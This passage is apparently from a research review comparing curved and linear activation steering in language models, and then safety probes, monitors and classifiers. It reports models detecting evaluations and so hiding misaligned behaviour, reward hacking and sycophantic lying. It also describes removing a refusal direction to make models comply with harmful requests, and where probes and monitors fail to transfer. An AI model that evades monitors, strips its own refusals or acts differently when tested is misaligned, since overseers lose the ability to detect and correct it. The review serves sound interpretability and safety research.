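The flat version gives ordinary linear steering, and the second version favours paths through regions where activations are common. On the circle of weekdays, the arc from Monday to Thursday is about 1.4 times as long as the straight path. The arc becomes the shorter route once the second version stretches distances through the empty middle by more than that factor.

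The third version, which favours paths along which the model's predictions change little, follows the order of the week only if its paths are restricted. Confident predictions of any two different days are almost equally far apart, so the shortest unrestricted path from Monday to Thursday would blend the two directly, without passing through Tuesday. Wurgaft and colleagues prevent this by allowing only predictions on a curve fitted to the model's normal outputs.

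In the experiments, they approximated the shortest path under the second measure by fitting a smooth curve through average activations, a method they call manifold steering. For the third measure, they searched for activations that would produce a chosen sequence of outputs. They did not solve for the shortest path under either measure.

### Results on weekdays, months, letters and ages

In their main experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They took activations from layer 28 of the model's 32, reduced them to 64 principal components and averaged the results for questions with the same correct answer. They joined the averages with a smooth curve, closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages. They fitted a second curve to the square roots of the model's average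 output probabilities.

The table shows three comparisons. The first is the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. The second is an "energy" score that measures how far the outputs stray from the output curve during steering (lower is better). The third is the fit (R²) between the activation curve and either a straight line or the path found by searching from outputs.

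| Task | Distance correlation, curve | Distance correlation, straight | Energy, curve | Energy, straight | Fit, path from outputs | Fit, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

For letters and ages, the distance correlations are weaker evidence of a shared shape than they appear. Both curves pass through the same values in the same order, so the distance between two values along either curve will mostly depend on how many steps separate them. With 91 ages, distances along two curves with unrelated shapes would have a correlation of about 0.98, even if the gaps between consecutive ages on each curve varied independently by half their average size.

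Manifold steering had 2.6 to 3.0 times less energy than linear steering. The absolute difference depends heavily on the task. Each score is a sum over 50 points on the path of

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

where p is the steered output and q is the nearest output on the curve. The sum Σ √(pᵢqᵢ) measures overlap and equals 1 when the two match. For weekdays, the scores correspond to a typical overlap of about 99% with manifold steering and 98% with linear steering. For ages, they correspond to 90% and 76%.

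The score also doesn't measure order. An output that jumped from Monday straight to Thursday would have almost no energy, because both ends are on the curve. The evidence about order comes from plots of the probabilities, which show that manifold steering moved probability steadily from each day to the next. With linear steering, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle of some paths unrelated tokens became more likely than any single answer. These jumps suggest that the real curves bend through more dimensions than a circle needs. If so, correcting the length would not be enough.

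Wurgaft and colleagues' comparison put linear steering at a disadvantage. Their manifold steering changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while their linear steering replaced the entire activation with a point on the line between two averages, which erased the prompt's other information. Ordinary linear steering keeps that information because it adds a vector to the activation. A straight path within the same 64 components would have been a fairer comparison, but they didn't include one, nor did they include a version of linear steering with corrected length. Steering strength was not an issue because both paths ran between fixed endpoints.

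The search from outputs gives some independent support, since it started from a straight line and moved towards the activation curve. For months, letters and ages, the search also penalised activations whose length differed from that of the two endpoints, which could have contributed to the bend. The weekday search had no such penalty and still reached a fit of 0.77.

Manifold steering takes little compute once the curve exists, but fitting the curve requires labelled examples of every intermediate value, the order of those values, and a decision about whether they form a loop. The search from outputs takes much more compute, up to about 80,000 evaluations of the model's remaining layers for a single path.

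Another experiment extended the method to two dimensions. The model read long random walks over a 5-by-5 grid whose squares were labeled with arbitrary words, such as "film" and "rain", and learned the layout from the prompt. Its activations formed a roughly hemispherical sheet. Steering along one axis of the fitted sheet moved the predictions across the grid and barely changed their position on the other axis, while steering along a straight line made them jump between the ends. This is stronger evidence than the distance correlations for letters and ages, because the sheet must reproduce a two-dimensional layout, not just an order.

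Wurgaft and colleagues also steered a small video model of a car in a valley. Steering along the straight path produced predicted frames with a blurred or ambiguously placed car, while steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. They report a correlation of 0.99 between activation and behaviour distances here too, but they calculated "behaviour" from the activations' distances to their averages, so some agreement was inevitable.

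### Curveball steering

A method that needs a known order can't easily handle traits such as power-seeking. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, need only examples with and without the trait. They use kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation among products of the activation's entries as well as the entries themselves. The similarity between two activations x and y is

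k(x, y) = (x · y + γ)ᵖ,

with p equal to 2 or 3 and γ a constant.

Write φ(h) for the activation's coordinates in this new space, of which they keep 20, and ψ for an approximate way back. The steering direction z is the difference between the average coordinates of the two groups, scaled to length 1. The steered activation is

h′ = ψ(φ(h) + αz) + h − ψ(φ(h)).

The last two terms add back what the 20 coordinates do not capture. A straight step in the new space can become a curved one in activation space, and its direction and length can differ from one activation to the next. With p = 1, the method reduces to a form of linear steering.

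The steering path depends as much on how kernel features are mapped back to activations as on the kernel itself. Suppose the weekdays lie on a unit circle, with p = 2 and γ = 1. If Monday's and Thursday's features are averaged in the kernel space, the activation whose features are closest to that average is the midpoint of the straight path between the two days, 0.22 from the circle's centre. The kernel alone therefore does not keep a path on the circle.

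Raval and colleagues first tested Curveball on artificial data. They placed two groups of points on patches of a sphere of radius 10/κ, where κ sets the curvature, and mapped the sphere into 512 dimensions. Linear steering and Curveball performed about equally when κ was below 2. When κ was above 10, Curveball's points were about three times closer to the surface than linear steering's. In 72.9% of all combinations of curvature and strength, Curveball got about as close to the target group as linear steering did, or closer.

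Two features of the test's design favoured Curveball. It mapped steered points back by taking a weighted average of the training points, so its results could hardly leave the region those points occupied, however strong the steering. The range of steering strengths also stayed the same as the sphere's radius shrank from 100 to 0.5, so a given step was 200 times larger relative to the sphere at the highest curvature than at the lowest. Linear steering may have failed at high curvature partly because it overshot, which a smaller α would have prevented.

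The tests on real models used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. For four behaviours, Raval and colleagues measured the largest increase in the probability that the model would choose the answer matching the behaviour in a two-option question. For four style traits, another language model rated the responses from 0 to 100, and the table gives the increase in that rating.

| Behaviour or trait | Phi, linear | Phi, Curveball | Llama, linear | Llama, Curveball |
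|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 2.1% | 93.4% | 21% | 17% |
| Self-awareness | 0.6% | 25.4% | 14% | 24% |
| Power-seeking | 2.9% | 14.9% | 16% | 47% |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3% | 6.7% | 15% | 28% |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |

Linear steering was better than Curveball on four of the eight Llama tests, by a wide margin for rudeness and humour, although according to the abstract Curveball "consistently outperforms" it. On Phi, linear steering was better for humour and the two methods were equal for excitement.

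The largest gains for Curveball came on Phi's two-option questions, where linear steering had almost no effect. That weak effect is suspicious, because linear steering changed the same model's style by 61 to 90 points. A strength of α = 1 means one unit of activation space for linear steering but one unit of kernel space for Curveball, so testing both over the same range of α would not make them comparable. Raval and colleagues took the best result from each sweep, but the linear sweep may have stopped too early. They did not test a linear version with corrected length, and the results do not show how much each method harmed fluency or changed other behaviour.

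They also try to show directly that activation space is curved. They train autoencoders on activations, then compare the shortest distance between two points, measured in activation space, with the straight-line distance between the autoencoder's codes for them. They expect the ratio of the first to the second to be 1 if the space is flat. But a decoder that doubled every length would give a ratio of 2 even in a flat space, so the ratios above 1 they found do not establish curvature.

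The linear vectors computed for separate clusters of activations point in quite different directions. This is better evidence that one global direction is a compromise, and it suggests that using a different straight vector for each cluster could be a simpler alternative to a kernel.

Curveball requires more computation than linear steering. Several times per token, it compares a new activation with up to 2,000 stored ones, and each round of comparisons takes about 4 million multiplications for Llama-3.2-1B. This is still small compared with the billion or more multiplications the model performs per token.

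### Steering an inferred average

*The Shape of Beliefs* tests whether steering can change one quantity without changing another. Llama-3.2-1B was given lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution, including its mean and spread. The average activations for distributions with means from 300 to 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, formed a curve.

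The researchers then tried to move the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the spread at 100. They took the vector from the average activation for 300 to the one for 700 and added half of it. The mean moved as intended, but the predictions became much more spread out. When they followed a smooth curve through the intermediate averages instead, the spread stayed close to 100. They plot the effect but do not quantify it.

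Correcting the length of the whole activation would not have helped, because the steering was applied to last-layer activations, which the model rescales to a standard length before computing its predictions.

It is a little surprising that the straight path failed. If the predictions were exactly normal, the score for a number x would be

μx/σ² − x²/(2σ²),

plus a constant that is the same for every x. With σ fixed, this score changes in a straight line as μ changes. Averaging the scores for 300 and 700 would therefore give exactly the scores for 500, with the same spread. Since scores before the softmax are linear in the rescaled activation, a straight path should nearly work. A plausible reason for the failure is that the model's predictions are not normal far from the mean. The midpoint depends on how unlikely the model considers 700 when the data centre on 300, and the model has little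 reason to get such a small probability right.

The term "off-manifold" also makes the wide spread sound more foreign to the model than it is. In another experiment, the mean of the list switched from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's mean adjusted quickly, but its predictions became broader at first and took about 300 more tokens to narrow again. So the model's activations also leave the curve of constant spread when it changes its own estimate.

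A second method used a separate probe for each of several means. Each probe was trained to distinguish nearby means and worked less well further along the curve, so the researchers gradually turned the steering direction as the mean changed. This kept the spread steady only for means between about 300 and 500.

An independent reproduction found the same difference between straight and curved steering and confirmed that turning the probe direction preserves the spread over part of the range. However, even with the original code, it could not match the reported accuracy of predicting a probe's direction from the probes on either side. This weakens the claim that the probe directions change smoothly but doesn't affect the main steering result, which doesn't use probes.

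Fitting the smooth curve requires activations to compute each intermediate mean. These are easy to collect for lists of numbers, but nobody has a comparable scale for most concepts in ordinary text.

### Learned paths for text and images

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, try to steer without labelled averages or a known order. They train an encoder that maps each activation to a code, so that the distance between two codes matches the difference between the model's output probabilities for a short list of answers, such as the seven weekdays. Steering then follows the shortest path, with length measured using the encoder. Training the encoder also takes less compute than calculating the output-based measure exactly, which would require derivatives of the model's remaining layers for every pair of activations.

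The experiments used the same four tasks as Wurgaft and colleagues, with linear steering and the labelled curve as baselines. At the end of the path, the method made the target answer 1.4 to 5.7 times as probable as the better baseline did. Its energy score was 12 times better for weekdays and 2.4 times better for months, but worse for letters and ages.

The higher probability at the end is not necessarily an advantage of curved paths, because a straight line to the same endpoint would end at the same probability. As described earlier, the energy score barely penalizes sudden jumps. This weakness matters more here because the training distances contain little information about order. A confident prediction of Monday is almost as far from a confident prediction of Tuesday as from one of Thursday.

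Intermediate values have a more natural use in images. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) studied FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. For each concept, they wrote prompts for five ordered stages, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and generated all five images from the same random noise. The activations for the middle stages lay off the straight line between those for the first and last.

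They fitted a one-dimensional curve c through the stages, together with a function e that estimates how far along the curve an activation is. Steering adds the difference between two points on the curve:

h′ = h + c(e(h) + α) − c(e(h)).

If the curve is straight, steering along it reduces to h + αv. Otherwise, the added vector depends on the starting point, which avoids using the Monday-to-Tuesday step to steer from Thursday.

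The linear baseline had access to the same five stages. On a fast version of FLUX.1, the curve raised the score from 0.108 to 0.170 on a measure of whether the image changes in the way the text describes. It also reduced FID, which measures how far a set of images differs from a reference set, from 47.9 to 28.6. The curve worked on two slower configurations without refitting. These gains are substantial, but each concept requires about 4,500 generated images for fitting and validation. The result is also about image models, where a user might want hair halfway between straight and coily, whereas a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday has no such use.

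### When a straight path is good enough

Many uses of steering need only the final value. If someone wants the model to answer "Thursday", a vector from the Monday average to the Thursday average ends at the same point as the curve. A curve is more useful when the target is an intermediate value, when the same intervention has to work from many starting points, or when nobody knows the right strength and overshooting is likely.

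Even for intermediate values, a researcher with labelled averages could take several short straight steps instead of one long one. Going from Monday to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday stays at least 0.90 from the centre of the weekday circle. This method uses the same labels as a smooth curve but needs no curve fitting. Wurgaft and colleagues and *The Shape of Beliefs* compare their curves only with the single long step. If short steps worked equally well, the benefit would come from knowing the intermediate points, and the smooth curve would add little.

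### No test of hyperbolic steering

These experiments concern bent curves and surfaces in ordinary flat space. Weekdays, ages and the mean of a distribution form loops or scales, with no hierarchy for a hyperbolic path to follow. Wurgaft and colleagues, Raval and colleagues, and *The Shape of Beliefs* do not test steering along the shortest paths of a hyperbolic space. The experiments closest to steering through a hierarchy are the edits described earlier that used straight directions to change the country and continent of a place name.

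Steering from one concept to its sibling should pass through something more general whether the hierarchy is hyperbolic or flat, so a test for hyperbolic space would need a different prediction. In hyperbolic space, the shortest path between siblings bends towards their parent, so steering from "bird" to "fish" should pass through something like "animal". In the flat tree with perpendicular branches, the straight line from "bird" to "fish" also passes closer to "animal". Its midpoint is 0.71 from "animal", while "bird" and "fish" are each 1 from it.

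## What changes for safety probes and safety steering

Curved steering has its clearest advantage at points between two values, which most safety work doesn't need. A monitor has to separate deceptive activations from honest ones, and an auditor usually wants to remove a trait altogether. Straight directions can do both. Hierarchy matters more than curvature for these uses because it affects whether a probe trained on one kind of deception or harm will detect another.

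### Safety tools that use one direction

Probes for truth and deception are mostly linear. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained logistic regression probes on activations from layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples of the kind it was trained on. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, so 0.5 is chance.

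Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a direction for reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without doing what the user wanted. Goodfire computed the direction as the difference between average activations on simple synthetic code examples. The direction is not specific to code, since it also activates strongly on ordinary internet text, including a passage about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning. The company sells interpretability tools, so independent replication would be valuable.

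Auditors have also used straight directions for steering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda and other Google DeepMind researchers, describes Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When the auditors subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly removed that awareness, so 8% may be an underestimate.

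In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. An automated pipeline computes them from a written description of the trait. Some directions need no training, because each neuron in a feed-forward layer always adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested these neuron vectors in open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The vectors steered model behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

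Refusal is the best-known case in which one direction turned out to be too few. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in a range of open chat models depended on a single direction r, the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless requests. With r scaled to length 1, replacing h with h − (h · r)r made the models comply with harmful requests. Adding r made them refuse harmless ones. In 2025 Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found whole cones of refusal directions, made up of the combinations

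a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + …, with no a below zero.

They also found refusal directions that work independently of one another. These results contradict the claim that refusal is one-dimensional, but not the claim that it is linear, because the cone of refusal directions has flat sides and lies in a linear subspace. A monitor or defence that covers only one direction may leave the others open.

### How hierarchy would limit a probe

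Suppose that kinds of harm follow the pattern of hierarchical orthogonality, so that each kind has a shared parent vector p plus a part u of its own. Let all these vectors have length 1 and be at right angles to one another, and put harmless text at zero. A probe built from the first kind alone points along p + u₁, and its scores on the first and second kinds are

(p + u₁) · (p + u₁) = 2,
(p + u₁) · (p + u₂) = 1.

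The natural threshold is 1, halfway between the average scores of harmless text and the kind of harm in the training data. The second kind of harm also has an average score of 1. With random noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction, the probe flags 92% of the first kind, 50% of the second, and 8% of harmless texts. Its AUROC on the second kind is still 0.84, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. A probe can therefore have a respectable AUROC on an unfamiliar kind of harm and still miss half of it.

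Training on more kinds helps, because the shared part stays the same while the specific parts average out:

| Training data | Probe direction | AUROC on a familiar kind | AUROC on a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind | p + u₁ | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Five kinds | p + (u₁ + … + u₅)/5 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Unlimited kinds | p | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The broad probe detects unfamiliar harms better than narrow probes do but is worse at detecting familiar ones, so a developer who knows which harms to expect might run several narrow probes alongside it.

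Hierarchy also affects the removal of directions. Removing the direction of p + u₁ from an activation p + u₂ leaves

½p − ½u₁ + u₂,

which still contains half of the shared part. Removing p itself would eliminate the shared part from every kind. A shared parent could also explain part of the refusal cone, because any positive mixture of p + u₁ and p + u₂ contains p. It would not explain the independent directions.

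### Where truth probes fail to transfer

In some cases, real truth probes transfer better than this example predicts, and in others much worse. Ying and colleagues assembled true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They adapted the ethical statements from an existing dataset and generated the rest with Google's Gemini-3-Pro. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the other four. They transferred more selectively to existing tests in which models lie about insider trading, deliberately underperform or lie while playing a role.

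Probes trained on the five ordinary types did barely better than chance on two further datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on each. In the first, the model had changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt asked for statements from a dishonest person, so a true statement violated the user's expectations and counted as the lie. In the earlier example, an AUROC of 0.55 would require the dot product between the two kinds of harm to fall from 1 to about 0.13, which would leave almost no shared parent.

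In the other direction, a probe trained on the inverted dataset scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types, well below chance. Positive shared parts can't produce this result, because they always push the score in the right direction. Plausibly, the activations still encode whether a statement is literally true, and the inverted labels trained the probe to treat literal truth as a sign of lying. That would amount to replacing p with −p for this dataset. But the example would then imply an equally bad result for ordinary probes on the inverted dataset, and they scored slightly above chance. The real geometry is evidently more complicated than one shared vector whose sign can flip.

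Transfer depends on more than similarity between kinds. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested truth probes on MMLU questions with Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on simple factual statements generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself, perhaps because clean training statements mattered more than a close match to the test. This differs from the example, where a probe for another kind never outperforms a probe for the right kind.

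Ying and colleagues could explain most of the variation in transfer with a modified cosine between the weights of two probes, a and b:

aᵀΣb / ( √(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb) ),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. Transfer scores followed it almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the close fit less mysterious. It is also unaffected by any reversible linear change of coordinates, unlike the ordinary cosine. But calculating it requires a probe already trained on the new domain, so it can't warn a developer about a kind of deception that nobody has labelled.

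Training a model for chat can also move these directions apart. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Developers should therefore retest probes after each round of training.

### A direction that fits every known kind

A single probe trained on all the domains did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that truth directions range from general to specific, and call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis.

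The joint probe alone doesn't establish a shared parent. If several kinds of lie had only their own perpendicular parts, the direction u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ would still score 1 on each of them. It would score 0 on a new kind, whereas a true parent would score 1. Ying and colleagues trained the joint probe on examples from every domain they tested it on, so its results fit either possibility. The transfer among the five ordinary types is better evidence for something shared, but only among those types.

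The steering results fit the idea that the general direction is a sum of other directions. Ying and colleagues first extracted general directions, removed them from the activations, and then extracted directions specific to each domain. They added the directions to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured its preference for correct over incorrect answers to 1,024 factual questions. Specific directions raised the log odds of a correct answer by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered them by 0.07. The sycophancy direction lowered them even more, and a general direction that partly consists of it would inherit some of that effect. However, changes of 0.05 and 0.07 in the log odds alter the odds by only 5 to 7%, so they are weak evidence about which directions the model relies on.

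The shared parts also don't clearly form a tree. Ying and colleagues erased the directions that predict one type of truth, then retrained the probes. The new probes transferred to some domains and failed on others, depending on which type had been erased. They describe the domains as having partly overlapping sets of directions. In a tree, two groups are either separate or one contains the other, so partial overlap may fit a lattice of attributes better.

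### Blending personas along a curve

The most relevant evidence for curvature comes from personas. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, collected about 2,000 character descriptions, 500 of them literary characters and the rest covering professions, demographics and values. They represented each persona by its average activation over 40 questions, minus the average with no persona. They argue that existing persona vectors interfere with one another and combine badly because the space is curved. But directions that are not perpendicular would also interfere in flat space, so these failures don't establish that the space is curved.

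To measure curvature, Xu and colleagues linked each persona to its nearest neighbours, found the shortest route between two personas through this network, and divided its length by the straight-line distance. They treat a ratio of 1 as flat. About 60% of random pairs had a ratio above 1.2, and a quarter had a ratio above 1.5.

These ratios are hard to interpret. The links are weighted so that a step counts as longer in directions where nearby personas vary little. Doubling every activation would double the straight-line distance but barely change the weighted route, so the ratio would fall by about half. Even with unweighted lengths, a route through a sparse network has to zigzag. By a rough calculation, normally distributed points in a flat space would typically give a ratio of about 1.4 with approximately the settings for Llama-3.1-8B: 2,000 points, 22 dimensions and links from each point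 to its 110 nearest neighbours. The ratio needs a matched flat baseline before it can count as evidence of bending.

Xu and colleagues also report negative curvature around fictional characters and positive curvature around professions. They used a network measure that compares the distance between two points with the distance between their neighbourhoods. This measure can be negative for a link between two separate clusters in flat space, so the negative values don't show that personas lie in hyperbolic space.

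The steering results are more useful because they don't depend on what the ratio means. Xu and colleagues steered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from one persona to another and ran a conversation at ten points along the way. The table covers the quarter of pairs with the highest ratios. Coherence is the average similarity of the model's replies at each point, and smoothness is the share of steps in which a personality score moved towards the target.

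| Path | Coherence, Llama | Smoothness, Llama | Coherence, Mistral | Smoothness, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Arc around the origin | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Chain of observed personas | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Smooth curve | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The arc corrects only the length, and it recovers little of the gain. The chain follows the same route as the smooth curve, but without the smoothing. It achieves most of the improvement in coherence on Llama and all of it on Mistral, but only about a third of the improvement in smoothness. So most of the coherence gain comes from knowing which personas lie in between.

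Replies that hardly varied would also score well on coherence, but human ratings also favored curved steering. For the high-ratio pairs, three raters gave curved steering an average of 3.91 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.18 for straight steering. For the quarter of pairs with the lowest ratios, the averages were 3.72 for curved steering and 3.65 for straight steering. Xu and colleagues recommend curved steering when the ratio is above 1.2.

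These experiments on blending two personas matter more for role-play and social simulation than for safety. A safety team would rarely want such a blend. It might want to suppress a harmful persona or detect drift towards one, but the experiments don't test either.

### Round and flat boundaries for harmful text

Curved boundaries are another way to go beyond straight directions. Safety Polytope, a 2025 method, draws several flat boundaries and classifies an activation as safe only if it is on the safe side of all of them. This amounts to running several linear probes and flagging the activation if any of them fires, which suits a parent concept with several known kinds of harm.

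Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, replaced the flat boundaries with round cones. If z is the encoded activation, a the tip of the cone, φ a unit vector along its axis and α its angle, the text counts as unsafe when

(z − a) · φ − ‖z − a‖ cos α > 0.

At 90 degrees the cosine is zero and the cone becomes a flat boundary. Unlike a refusal cone, this cone has a curved surface, but the surface is a boundary around harmful activations, and a good fit doesn't imply that the activation space is curved.

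Uehara and colleagues trained the classifiers on the last layer of Qwen3.5-9B, using a dataset with 14 categories of harm. On 29,414 test examples from all categories, the cones reached 95.6% accuracy and the flat boundaries 94.0%. They attribute the flat version's lower score to the unequal lengths of its vectors, which the other versions rescaled. Their negative result with cylinders supports this explanation. Of the 36 radii, 27 shrank to zero, which left mostly pairs of flat boundaries with rescaled vectors. That version scored 95.0%, so at most about 0.6 of the 1.6 points can plausibly come from the cone's round shape. The original flat version missed the smallest share of harmful text, 5.2%, but it raised more false alarms.

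The advantage disappeared when they trained a separate classifier for each category. Of the 12 categories with results for both shapes from the same starting method, the cone was more accurate in five, the flat boundaries in five, and two were tied.

The more useful finding is that two flat boundaries worked best for 12 of the 14 categories when a sparse autoencoder encoded the activations, with accuracies of about 95 to 99%. Uehara and colleagues regard this as suggestive support for the linear representation hypothesis. But the autoencoder's encoder is nonlinear and kept training alongside the classifier, so boundaries that are flat in its output are not flat in the original activations. The study also lacks a single linear probe as a baseline and doesn't test adversarial prompts or text from other datasets.

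High classification accuracy added little protection. In a test of 482 prompts on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, adding the flat-boundary check raised the share of harmful requests blocked from 82.4% to 84.1% but lowered the share of helpful requests allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%. A separate 8-billion-parameter safety model that checked the outputs blocked 83.0% of harmful requests and allowed 95.5% of helpful ones. However, the flat-boundary check took 0.18 milliseconds, compared with about 59 for the safety model.

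### The case for linear tools and for richer ones

Speed is a strong advantage of linear tools, since a monitor may have to check every token of every conversation. They also need little data. Goodfire's direction came from simple synthetic examples, whereas *PersonaManifold* needed about 80,000 responses to map one model's personas. A person can audit a direction by reading the texts that score highest on it. If a linear probe fails on a new kind of deception, an obvious first remedy is to add training examples of that kind, and a curved probe would probably need them too.

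The case for richer tools is strongest when a property varies along a strongly bent curve. Suppose the severity of a harm runs along three quarters of a circle, and a developer builds a probe from the difference between the mildest and most severe cases. The probe's score peaks five sixths of the way along the curve and then falls. The most severe cases score the same as cases two thirds of the way along, and an alarm set at 90% of the peak would miss the worst 7%. Researchers have found curves for dates and numbers, but in the studies of truth and harm described here, they didn't look for a strongly bent curve. Plotting average scores against severity would be an easy way to check.

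Richer tools, such as sparse autoencoders, may also help by suggesting candidates when nobody knows what to look for. But absorption makes sparse autoencoders risky as monitors. A latent for deception in general might not activate on a common, specific form of deception, just as the latent for words starting with S did not activate on "short".

Anthropic still uses linear methods for some of this work. In October 2026 it described an improved lens, a tool for reading out the concepts in a middle layer. The new version fits a separate matrix to each cluster of activations, which could capture different geometry in different regions. But it then merges the matrices into one linear map per layer using a weighted combination. The weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings.

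The largest recent change in practice is the move towards translating activations into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours safety work that can produce results within 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

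Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one such tool, made of two copies of the language model. One turns an activation into a written description, the other turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

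This tool uses a whole language model to read activations, so it can in principle use curves, hierarchies or any other arrangement without a researcher specifying the shape. It is also much harder to audit than a direction. Training rewards descriptions that help the second copy rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true, so a description could contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. A linear probe could serve as one such check and could then scan for the same problem at a much larger scale, but like any other probe, it would need testing on unfamiliar cases. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.
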